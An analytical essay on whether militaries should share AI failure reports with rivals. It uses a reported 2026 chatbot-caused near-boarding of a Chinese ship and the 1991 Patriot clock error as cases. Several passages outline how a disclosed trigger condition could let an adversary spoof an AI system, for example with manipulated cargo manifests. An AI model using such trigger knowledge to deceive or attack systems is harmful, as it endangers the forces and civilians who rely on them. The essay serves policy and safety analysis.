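# Sharing military AI failure reports with an adversary that could exploit them

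## What a military AI failure report contains and why a rival might be shown one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones and plan operations. A failure report records an accident, a near miss or a known weakness in one of these systems, along with its cause and the conditions in which it arose. Militaries normally keep these reports to themselves. The argument for showing some of them to a rival state is that a rival that has been warned may avoid the same accident and is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. The argument against is that the same report can teach the rival how to deceive or attack the system.

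### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. CNN broke the story on 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces, had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a summary for the shipping news site gCaptain, the chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced a false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when it circulated.

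Commanders began preparing to intercept the vessel. Aircraft took off, and an armed party got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found out what the chatbot had contributed, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

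This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name, and not all of them vouched for every detail. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four describe the boarding party, while one of those two and a third person describe the aircraft. A single source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", the phrases that headlines repeated, and the second phrase is that person's judgement of what might have happened. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had not replied by the time of the AFP story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Several sources therefore support the outline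 of the story, but no published document or official statement confirms it.

China seems to have learned of the episode from the press. The Chinese-language Global Times ran the story within hours, and its article, 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), credits CNN for the facts and notes that nobody has disclosed which ship it was. Three days after CNN's report, a New York Times journalist asked the foreign ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that he was not aware of it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). His answer is weak evidence of what Beijing knew, because a state-linked newspaper had been carrying the story for two days and President Xi was due in Washington that week, which gave the ministry a reason to avoid the subject. Better evidence that China relied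 on the press is that the Chinese coverage adds no facts of its own. Washington may still have told Beijing privately, though no public account mentions it.

### Accidents, near misses and what sets them off

An accident is an event in which a failure causes harm, while a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but was stopped in time. The ship incident was a near miss because a second look at the intelligence stopped it.

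An incident aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg shows the difference between an accident and a near miss, although it was a misidentification at sea and not necessarily an AI failure. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* retells the investigation's findings. Between 11:25 and 11:26 one night in the Red Sea, the ship fired two missiles at two American fighter jets. The first missile hit, which was an accident. The crew also targeted a third jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it, which was a near miss. The second jet is harder to classify, because the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind it and fell into the sea by luck, without anyone intervening. A report on such an event should say whether a check or luck prevented the harm, since a commander can count on a working check the next time but not on luck.

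The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draws the line differently. Its monitor of AI events separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which the harm is only potential. The monitor's entry *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) classes Chinese companies' use of AI to track and publish US force movements as an incident. The ship that nobody boarded would presumably count as a hazard, alongside purely theoretical dangers. That grouping is too coarse for a military, because a near miss is evidence that the failure occurs in service.

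A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. A trigger condition is the set of circumstances or inputs that produces it. In the ship case, the failure mode was probably the familiar one in which a chatbot gives a definite answer that its data do not support. The Maritime Executive relates that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, which is some evidence that the fault repeats. Nobody outside the US government knows the trigger condition. It might have been an ambiguous entry in the manifest, the mixture of open and secret sources, or the way the analyst put the question.

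### The parts of a report

A usable failure report has six parts: the event, the system and its version, the cause, the trigger condition, the logs and data, and the repair status. The ship case illustrates what goes into each part and how much of that information news readers still lack.

The event is what happened, when and where, and how it ended. The press has covered this part fairly well but has reported little about the system and its version. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, writes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. 环球时报, also citing CNN, adds that people familiar with the military's AI systems thought it was probably a commercial model under a different label. This matters a good deal to a rival because its own offices may use the same commercial model,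 or a close relative, with the same fault, whereas a fault in a purpose-built American system may have no counterpart in China. The version matters because developers keep changing their models, and a fault in one release can be missing from the next.

A military AI failure nearly always has causes at several levels. The AFP story in The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst in its summary line and to the chatbot in its text. Both are defensible, since the chatbot's output was wrong, the analyst passed it on, and the standard format made it look like conventional work. The underlying problem, Schuler reports, is that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. 环球时报 cites some Chinese social media users who argued that the US military was blaming AI for an old weakness in its intelligence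 analysis. As earlier examples, the article gives the false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. These users have a point, because a report that named only the chatbot would lead a rival to examine its software, when the more useful lesson may be that nobody had to check the finding against a second source before aircraft took off.

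The logs and data consist of the analyst's question, the documents the chatbot drew on, its answer, the draft and the final report. An engineer can use them to try to reproduce the failure and find the trigger condition if the first investigation missed it. In the ship case, they would include intercepted communications about a Chinese vessel. Giving them to Beijing would expose how the United States collects intelligence as well as how its chatbot errs, and exposing the collection methods might well do more damage. That objection is not specific to AI, and it would remain even if the military had already repaired the chatbot.

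Repair status records whether and where the owner has fixed the fault. The fix window is the time from when the owner learns of a fault until it is repaired in all fielded systems, meaning those that forces are using rather than those in development or testing. A repair can be a new version of the software or a rule that a second analyst must check the output. Where each command chooses its own tools, as Schuler describes, one command may fix a fault that remains at another, and the official who fills in this part may not know how many other commands have it.

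### Four versions, and the dilemma

An official does not have to choose between handing over the whole file and staying silent. The report can exist in four versions, from thinnest to thickest:

- A notice states only that an unintended event took place.
- A cause summary names the class of cause but not the trigger condition.
- A condition report adds the trigger condition in general terms.
- A full report is the complete version, with data from which an engineer could reproduce the failure.

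Choosing among them is difficult because the details that help a rival avoid an accident overlap with those that help it cause one. Suppose the chatbot goes wrong whenever a manifest lists a certain kind of industrial valve together with a certain port. A Chinese shipping line that knew this could describe its cargo more fully and prevent a false alarm. Someone else could use the same information to write manifests that trigger the error, either to send American aircraft after an innocent ship or to hide one real shipment among a dozen false alarms. This would be spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals or data that it accepts as real. Special Operations Command already worries about this general kind of deception. Its head, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according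 to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

### Why tell a rival anything

Rivals have exchanged sensitive information before as part of confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce the risk of unintended conflict, usually without limiting weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies the idea to military AI. States can take such steps alone, in pairs or in larger groups, and the steps generally involve transparency, notification and monitoring. The precedents the paper cites include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for operating near each other, and the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one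 another's territory.

A failure report would be unusual among these measures because it shows a rival where a state's forces are weak. An observation flight shows the rival what forces the state has, and may even impress it.

The case for sharing a report anyway starts with how AI systems fail. CNAS describes them as brittle, meaning that a system can perform well in tests and then fail badly in conditions it wasn't designed for. An autonomous drone or boat in contested waters may follow its programming exactly and still do something no commander wanted. The other side sees only the action and has to guess the intent. CNAS also expects competition to push militaries to cut tests short to field systems first, which would cause more accidents. The Pentagon is in a hurry to adopt AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force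 and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers."

The two benefits to a rival require different information. A notice may be enough to keep a malfunction from looking like an attack, if it arrives quickly and the rival believes it. Had the boarding gone ahead, Beijing would have needed to hear within hours that the intelligence was wrong, but it would not have needed any account of chatbots. A report meant to keep the rival from having the same accident can arrive weeks later, but it has to include something about the cause, and perhaps about the trigger condition. CNAS itself says confidence-building measures are no panacea, and notes that competition between states today differs from that of the Cold War, when the idea became prominent.

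Some Chinese experts have asked for something close to a thin report. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and that the priority should be to stop technical failures from growing into security crises. A notice or a cause summary would fit that description. This view is to be expected from someone on the side that would have received the ship report, speaking in a state-linked paper, but it does suggest that some people in Beijing would not see a thin report as an insult. On 28 September the foreign ministry said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States on AI, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026). Axios wrote that month that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents.

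### Two fields with long practice

People in civil aviation and cybersecurity have spent decades working out how to share information about failures with outsiders, but each field's approach depends on an assumption that does not hold between military rivals.

Aviation safety reporting assumes no attacker. Pilots, airlines and investigators share what went wrong because they have in mind causes such as ice, fatigue and badly marked runways, which publicity doesn't make worse. Aviation handles hijackers and other attackers separately, as a security matter, with much tighter rules on who may read what. The secrecy in safety reporting mostly protects the person who reports. De-identification, or removing details that identify the people or units involved, lets a pilot admit a mistake without fear of punishment. It would do little to protect a military AI system, because a report with every name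 removed can still contain the condition that triggers the failure.

Cybersecurity assumes an attacker from the start. Its standard practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to tell those who can fix a software flaw first, and others after a set time. The attacker may well read what is eventually published, but the discoverer rarely sets out to inform them. AFP raised a case from the same month as CNN's story in a question recorded in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). Calif, an American security firm, had built an AI-assisted hacking tool that could get into personal accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. Calif notified Tencent, the app's owner, and Tencent said it had fixed the problem.

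That warning crossed the same political divide as a report on the ship would, but it went to the company that had the flaw and could repair it. A military that reports its own failure to a rival is informing a state that cannot repair the flaw and might want to exploit it.

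## Estimating the safety gained by telling a rival

A rival that learns of a fault in another country's system may have a similar fault in its own, and if it fixes that fault, its forces will cause fewer accidents. Telling the rival might also make a later malfunction look less like an attack. If the rival shares its own failure reports in return, both sides can learn about rare failures sooner. Each gain depends on conditions that an official can judge, at least roughly, before weighing the gain against the danger.

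### Fewer accidents on the other side

For a warning to prevent an accident, the rival must have the same fault, not already know about it, believe the report and then repair its system. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, all four would be met about one time in sixteen. The real odds vary a great deal from case to case, but because the chances multiply, a report that seems useful to its author may change nothing abroad. For the warning to make anyone outside the rival country safer, the accident must also be one that would have harmed them, such as a drone straying over a border and possibly starting a crisis, rather than crashing in the rival's own desert.

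The gain also depends on whether, and how soon, the rival would have found the fault without help. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, grants that China's AI researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets as their American counterparts eventually. If the same is true of faults, a warning prevents only the accidents that would have happened before the rival found the fault itself. If a fault would cause one serious accident every two years and the rival would find it unaided in six months, the warning prevents a quarter of an accident on average.

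The best candidates for sharing are faults in equipment or working habits that both militaries have. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a Berkeley research group, cites the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The navy had introduced touchscreen controls, and confusion about their settings contributed to the accident. This was not an AI failure, but any navy fitting touchscreens could use the lesson, and sharing it would reveal very little about American weapons. The near miss with the Chinese ship, first reported by CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), offers a similar lesson about checking a chatbot's findings.

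Software is harder to judge. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can adapt one of today's large AI models to tasks as different as summarising intelligence and selecting targets. A fault that two countries share through a commercial model could therefore show up in quite different jobs. But models do not perform equally well across languages, according to the workshop proceedings, so a fault that appears when an American analyst asks a question in English may be absent when a Chinese analyst asks it in Chinese.

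### Making a claim of malfunction believable

If an autonomous boat fired on a foreign patrol vessel, its owner would say the boat had malfunctioned whether or not that was true, so the statement alone would be weak evidence. The 2024 article by Shoker and colleagues suggests that a state could strengthen such a statement by using system cards, which are documents that describe an AI system's purpose, limits and test performance. If a state has already disclosed a vulnerability that later causes an incident, its statement that the system malfunctioned "may be more credible", and the other side would then be less likely to escalate. A failure report sent in advance ought to have the same effect, because it also records the weakness before the state needs an excuse.

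The numbers in this example are invented. The rival has a report that the boat's software often classes patrol vessels as hostile in heavy rain, and the incident happens in heavy rain. Before considering the weather, the rival thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose 60 per cent of the boat's real malfunctions happen in heavy rain, while an attack ordered without regard to the weather would happen in heavy rain 10 per cent of the time. Heavy rain is then six times as likely if the incident was an accident as if it was an attack, so the rival should raise its estimate of an accident from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent.

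After sending the report, the owner could order a deliberate attack on a rainy day and blame the fault. If the rival believed that the owner would always do this, rain would be evidence against an accident, and the estimate would fall to about 38 per cent. This worry predates the proposal. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, warned at a conference on AI ethics that states might blame malfunctioning systems "instead of taking responsibility for their decisions", according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Asaro was talking about accountability in general, but a fault that the owner had already reported would make such an excuse easier to use.

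The narrower the disclosed fault, the harder it is to use as an excuse for a deliberate attack. If the fault occurs only in certain weather, in certain places and with certain types of target, a state that wants to sink a particular ship on a particular day can't rely on those conditions being met. A vague disclosure, such as "the boat sometimes misidentifies vessels", would excuse almost any attack and so should persuade almost nobody. Credibility therefore depends mostly on describing what triggers the fault, which requires at least a condition report. A notice sent after an incident is still useful because it is fast, but the rival has more reason to believe it if a detailed report came first. Repair also limits the excuse, because a state that has announced a fix cannot easily blame the same fault a year later.

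The excuse is also less useful in law than in a crisis. In *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, Albader (2023) imagines that a government deploys an autonomous weapon to save lives and the weapon starts attacking everyone, including civilians. The government could argue that it is not responsible under the law of state responsibility, but Albader calls that argument weak. Force majeure can excuse a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply with an obligation. A state can hardly call a fault unforeseen if it described that fault to a rival months earlier. Disclosure may therefore help a state show that it did not intend an attack, but make it harder to deny that it owes compensation. That should deter some states from abusing disclosure, though not one that mainly wants to avoid retaliation.

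Shoker and colleagues support the credibility argument with reasoning, but not with a case or an experiment. A simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is relevant to the problem but does not directly test disclosure as a remedy. Payne, of King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, there was a small chance that the program would replace a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the games. The side that had the accident did not disclose it, and the opponent read the move as deliberate.

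This supports the view that an unexplained accident looks like an attack, although the players were AI models and human leaders might react differently. Payne's design also made this result more likely. The players' memory of old moves faded unless an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions, so an undisclosed accident could keep looking like a betrayal for the rest of the game. Because the players kept quiet about their accidents, the games cannot show whether disclosure would have calmed anyone.

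Real incidents suggest that a disclosure should cover the crew as well as the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to the 2023 proceedings by Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the operators went with the first reading. A nearby ship's commander had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment. An earlier report on identification errors in the software would have explained only part of what happened. The proceedings therefore recommend that system cards for military use describe the risks of human-machine interaction and of relying too much on the system, so that outsiders can understand an accident.

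### Pooling experience of rare failures

If a military has operated a system for thousands of hours without seeing a particular failure, it can estimate the highest rate at which that failure is likely to occur. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on r at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/T, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, a military can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000 hours.

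If a rival has operated the same kind of system for another 3,000 hours, also without a failure, the pooled record is 6,000 clean hours and the bound on the failure rate falls by half, to 1 in 2,000. Pooling also makes failures more likely to be found. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 hours, one military has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the failure in its own 3,000 hours, while the two together have about a 45 per cent chance.

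The calculation works only for causes of failure that both systems share, and most pairs of systems will share some causes but not others. The rival's 3,000 clean hours lower the bound on failures from shared causes to 1 in 2,000. They are not evidence about faults that exist only in one's own system, so the bound on those stays at 1 in 1,000. Since all of the remaining risk might come from those faults, the bound on the system's total failure rate also stays at 1 in 1,000. An official who simply added up the hours would think the system twice as safe as the evidence warrants. Conditions of use matter too, because hours in calm water are poor evidence about how a system performs in storms.

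This calculation needs operating hours, including the uneventful ones, as well as failure reports, and a military may be reluctant to tell a rival how much it uses a system. It also depends on honest reporting. In the 2023 proceedings, Shoker and colleagues list among the unresolved questions how the parties to an incident-sharing agreement could be sure of accurate reporting and what would count as an incident. They also warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. If a rival hides its failures and reports only uneventful hours, the pooled bound will understate the risk.

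A rival that admits to a failure may be more useful than one that reports none. One failure in the pooled 6,000 hours gives a bound of about 1 in 1,260, only a little better than either side could reach with its own clean record. But both sides now know that the failure exists, which they could not have learned from any number of clean hours, and if the report includes the cause, they can look for it in other systems. This gain is also the only one that depends on the rival sending reports in return, since a state that sends reports and receives none adds nothing to its own experience.

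### What others have proposed sharing

The better-known proposals for cooperation on military AI mostly concern testing and conduct, not individual failures. "AI and International Stability", a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. It compares this to how the US military promotes rigorous legal reviews of weapons but does not share its review of any specific weapon. The paper also suggests common international standards for testing, and joint civilian research on AI safety modeled on the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

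Better testing could prevent many kinds of accident, including those that nobody has had yet, whereas a failure report deals with one fault. Horowitz and Scharre concede that this is also the main drawback, because a rival that learns to test well will field military AI that works better. A state has to judge whether it is in more danger from an adversary's reliable weapons or from its unreliable ones. They think sharing only high-level information about the testing process would reduce the problem somewhat. Another weakness is that nobody could enforce testing standards or verify compliance.

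One proposal for handling accidents is an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near foreign forces, and could also include advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for questions during incidents. Such an agreement would do more to help rivals avoid misreading each other's craft than to help them fix faults. A foreign navy can watch whether a drone boat follows the rules even though it cannot inspect the boat's code. Similar agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed deals on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued.

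Imbrie and Kania, in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), go a step closer to sharing technical material. CSET's short article setting out their ideas, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, starts with common definitions and talks among unofficial experts, then moves to shared methods for testing and verifying AI systems, which militaries might eventually discuss directly. If this goes well, governments could open channels for sharing research that makes unintended use of force less likely, such as failsafe mechanisms or algorithms that supervise other algorithms. Imbrie and Kania admit that the exchange could be one-sided or that a rival could exploit it, and they share the worry that more reliable AI would let competitors deploy military systems faster and more effectively.

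Neither paper proposes giving a rival a file on a specific failure. Both support sharing safety information in general, but they offer weaker support for sharing a condition report on a system that forces are using.

### Whether the lesson travels, and what the rival does with it

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. Ding finds that complex safety technology is hard to transfer unless specialists from both sides work closely together, and that this contact exposes secrets. A state trying to help can therefore end up withholding the part that makes the technology work or revealing more than it intended.

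The standard example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND says that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, though CSET says only that it offered to. RAND credits the success to earlier contact between the two countries' experts. A lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Competition has now derailed official engagement between Washington and Beijing even on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. This comes ten years after the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI and two Chinese organisations still brought experts together there in July 2026.

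Ding's finding is probably a weaker objection to sharing a warning than to sharing a device. If a rival learns that another military's analysts passed on AI findings without a second source, it can write its own rule requiring one without a visit from an American engineer. But if the fault arose from how engineers combined data from two sensors, the rival may need to ask questions before it can tell whether its own design has the same problem. Lessons about procedure should therefore be easier to share than lessons about the inside of a model.

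A rival that learns from a shared failure report may respond by taking more risks. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they expected that better control over launches would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. If a repair halves an AI system's accident rate per hour and the rival then uses the system twice as much, the number of accidents stays the same. If the rival uses it three times as much, accidents rise by half. The rival might also move the system to more dangerous work, such as patrolling disputed waters, where each accident would matter more.

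Whether this would happen depends on how much worries about reliability are holding the rival back now. Imbrie and Kania left that question out of their brief and called for more work on it. A military that rushes systems into use regardless of their faults would gain safety from a repair without changing its plans, so the objection is weakest for the rivals whose accidents are the most worrying. A failure report, unlike a lock, is also bad news about a technology. A general who reads that a foreign system opened fire by mistake may become more cautious about similar systems at home. Fixing one fault in a system the rival already uses seems less likely to embolden it than sharing a general method for making AI reliable, though this is a guess.

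The danger also varies with the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses areas of safety research one by one against four risks of working with a rival. RAND more simply separates technical from nontechnical subjects, arguing that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable. It suggests that the "safer bet" may be to avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management or incident reporting.

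RAND, however, uses "incident reporting" to mean the experience of running a reporting scheme. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and the commentary suggests that American officials could learn from how this had worked. An official could fairly cite it in favour of telling a rival how one's own military collects and investigates failures. It doesn't support sharing a condition report, because a trigger condition is the kind of technical detail that RAND wants to protect. A cause summary about a missing procedure falls somewhere between the two, and RAND cautions that even some nontechnical cooperation could encourage the rival to use its systems more boldly.

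## Estimating what a failure report gives an attacker

Safety engineers care about how often a failure happens by chance. That rate hardly matters to an attacker, who may be able to create the conditions for the failure or wait until they arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone meets a certain pattern of signals by accident on one flight in 10,000, and that its navigation fails nine times in ten when this happens. The fault is rare for the drone's owner, but a rival that can produce the signals at will can make the drone fail on 90 per cent of attempts.

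An official therefore can't judge the danger of a report from the accident rate. Five questions about the failure give a better estimate.

### The five questions

A failure report's value to a rival depends partly on whether the rival can bring about the trigger condition. Some conditions are easy to arrange, such as a phrase in a cargo manifest or paint on the roof of a truck. A rival can't cause heavy rain but can wait for it, so it could still exploit the boat that mistakes patrol vessels for hostile craft in such weather. Conditions inside the owner's organisation, such as a tired crew or a badly set console, are harder for a rival to produce.

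A failure report is more useful to an attacker if the failure recurs reliably. Conventional software usually makes the same error whenever it gets the same inputs, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. A rival can't plan a raid around a fault that appears one time in twenty. Such a fault is still useful, though, if failed attempts do the attacker no harm and nobody notices them. Twenty independent attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

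Whether the failure helps the rival depends on the direction of the error. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests software that compares satellite images of the same place at two dates. The paper distinguishes three errors: missing a real change, reporting a false one, and noticing a change but mislabeling it. A rival that is secretly building a missile site would want the software to miss it. False alarms would help a rival that wanted to exhaust the analysts. In the boat case, the rival gains little from getting its own patrol vessels shot at, although a third party that wanted to start a fight between the two states might benefit.

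*Is the flaw still in fielded systems?* Knowing about a fault is of little use to an attacker once the owner has repaired it everywhere. The official should check that the repair worked, because a new version can inherit an old flaw. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a pattern that misled one driving model also misled a related model after retraining.

A rival may be able to learn about the flaw without the report. It may have watched the failure happen, it may run the same commercial model and be able to test it in private, or it may find the flaw independently. In these cases, the report mostly lets the rival learn sooner what it would have learned anyway.

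If the answers were independent chances, an official could multiply them:

D = c × f × s × (1 − k) × v

Here D is the expected harm from disclosure; c is the chance that the rival can produce the trigger condition when it wants to; f is the chance that the system then fails; s is the share of fielded systems that still have the flaw; k is the chance that the rival already knows about the flaw or would find out in time; and v is the harm if the rival succeeds. With invented values of 0.5 for c, 0.9 for f, 0.8 for s and 0.4 for k, D is about 22 per cent of v.

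The answers aren't independent. A rival skilled enough to produce the trigger condition is also more likely to have found the flaw already, and in that case multiplying the answers overstates the danger. Multiplication understates the danger if the rival can use the flaw many times before the owner notices. The formula is probably most useful for showing which answer matters. If c is close to zero, an official can ignore the rest. If k is uncertain, the official may want to ask intelligence staff about it before arguing over the wording of the report.

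### What each part of a report adds

Some of the six parts of a failure report help an attacker much more than others. The ratings below are judgments, and they assume that systems with the flaw are still in use.

| Part of the report | Value to an attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Usually low | The rival may have seen it, and it does not say how to repeat it |
| System and version | Low to medium | It tells the rival which forces have the flaw and which similar models to study |
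| Cause | Low to medium | It narrows the search for the trigger condition |
| Trigger condition | High | It tells the rival what to produce or wait for |
| Logs and data | High | The rival can reproduce the failure and measure how reliable it is |
| Repair status | Low alone, high with the trigger condition | It shows where the flaw remains, and perhaps for how long |

Repair status can change how useful the rest of the report is to the rival. Reporting that every unit has the repair makes the other five parts much safer to share. But if the report identifies which four of nine bases have it, the rival can attack the other five, which raises s in the formula from five-ninths to 1.

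Danger normally rises most between the cause summary and the condition report, because the condition report adds the trigger condition. Unfortunately, the trigger condition is also the detail that makes a later claim of malfunction believable. A cause summary is only safe if the cause does not reveal the trigger condition. A rival that reads "an error in combining two sensors" still has a lot to work out, but one that reads "an error that accumulates in the clock" could easily infer that it should wait.

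### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

An accident involving that kind of error happened in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. The flaw was repaired long ago and the details are public, so we can work out how useful each piece of information would have been to the enemy. The main source is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress.

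The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours at a time. In the Gulf, the Army put Patriot batteries in permanent positions and used them against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about Mach 5.

When a Patriot radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next, and the system searched only that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud and could fire. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate.

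The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one-third does in decimal, and the computer cut them off to fit its 24-bit registers. The stored number was too small by about one part in 2^20 (roughly one in a million). After 100 hours (360,000 seconds), the calculated time was 360,000/2^20 = 0.3433 seconds behind.

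This alone should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other almost eliminates the error. Skeel's July 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why that did not happen. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time to cope with fast missiles, but the program needed the conversion in about half a dozen places and they did not update all of them. Because of this partial update, the computer subtracted a slightly wrong time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

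GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which fits Skeel's "more than half a kilometer". At either speed, the battery would have been searching the wrong area. According to the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours.

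The Army learned of the problem from an ally. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February 1991 the Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working, although simple proportion would have shown that a 20 per cent shift after eight hours becomes 50 per cent after twenty.

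On 21 February the Project Office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said that new software was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as very long. On 25 February, Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to engage a Scud that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

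### What Iraq would have gained

If Iraq had received a report on 21 February with no detail except that Patriot tracking could fail, it would have gained almost nothing. Every air defence system misses sometimes, and Iraq was already firing Scuds at places that Patriots defended. Iraq could not have learned from the report when to fire, or at which battery.

The statement "It fails after long continuous running" would have been much more useful to Iraq. The fault was reliable because the error grew in proportion to running time. Iraq could not control how long a Patriot ran, but the continuing threat of Scud attacks gave crews a reason to leave it on, so Iraq was unknowingly helping to create the trigger condition. To exploit the fault deliberately, Iraq would also have needed to know how long a particular battery had been on.

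Even so, at least at Dhahran, knowing when the battery was vulnerable would have helped an attacker less than it might seem. In a run of 100 hours, the battery could not track Scuds for roughly the last 80. A Scud fired at a random moment in the run would have had an 80 per cent chance of arriving during that period, and perfect knowledge could have raised this only to 100 per cent. If the crew had restarted the system once a day, the battery would have been vulnerable for the last four hours of every 24. A Scud fired at random would then have had a 17 per cent chance of arriving in those hours, and knowing when to fire would have made this six times as likely. Disclosure helps an attacker most when the failure occurs reliably under conditions that seldom arise by chance.

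The attacker's gain also depends on how well the system works without the fault. Skeel notes that people had expressed serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. If a battery without the fault would have missed most of them, knowing about the fault was worth less to an attacker.

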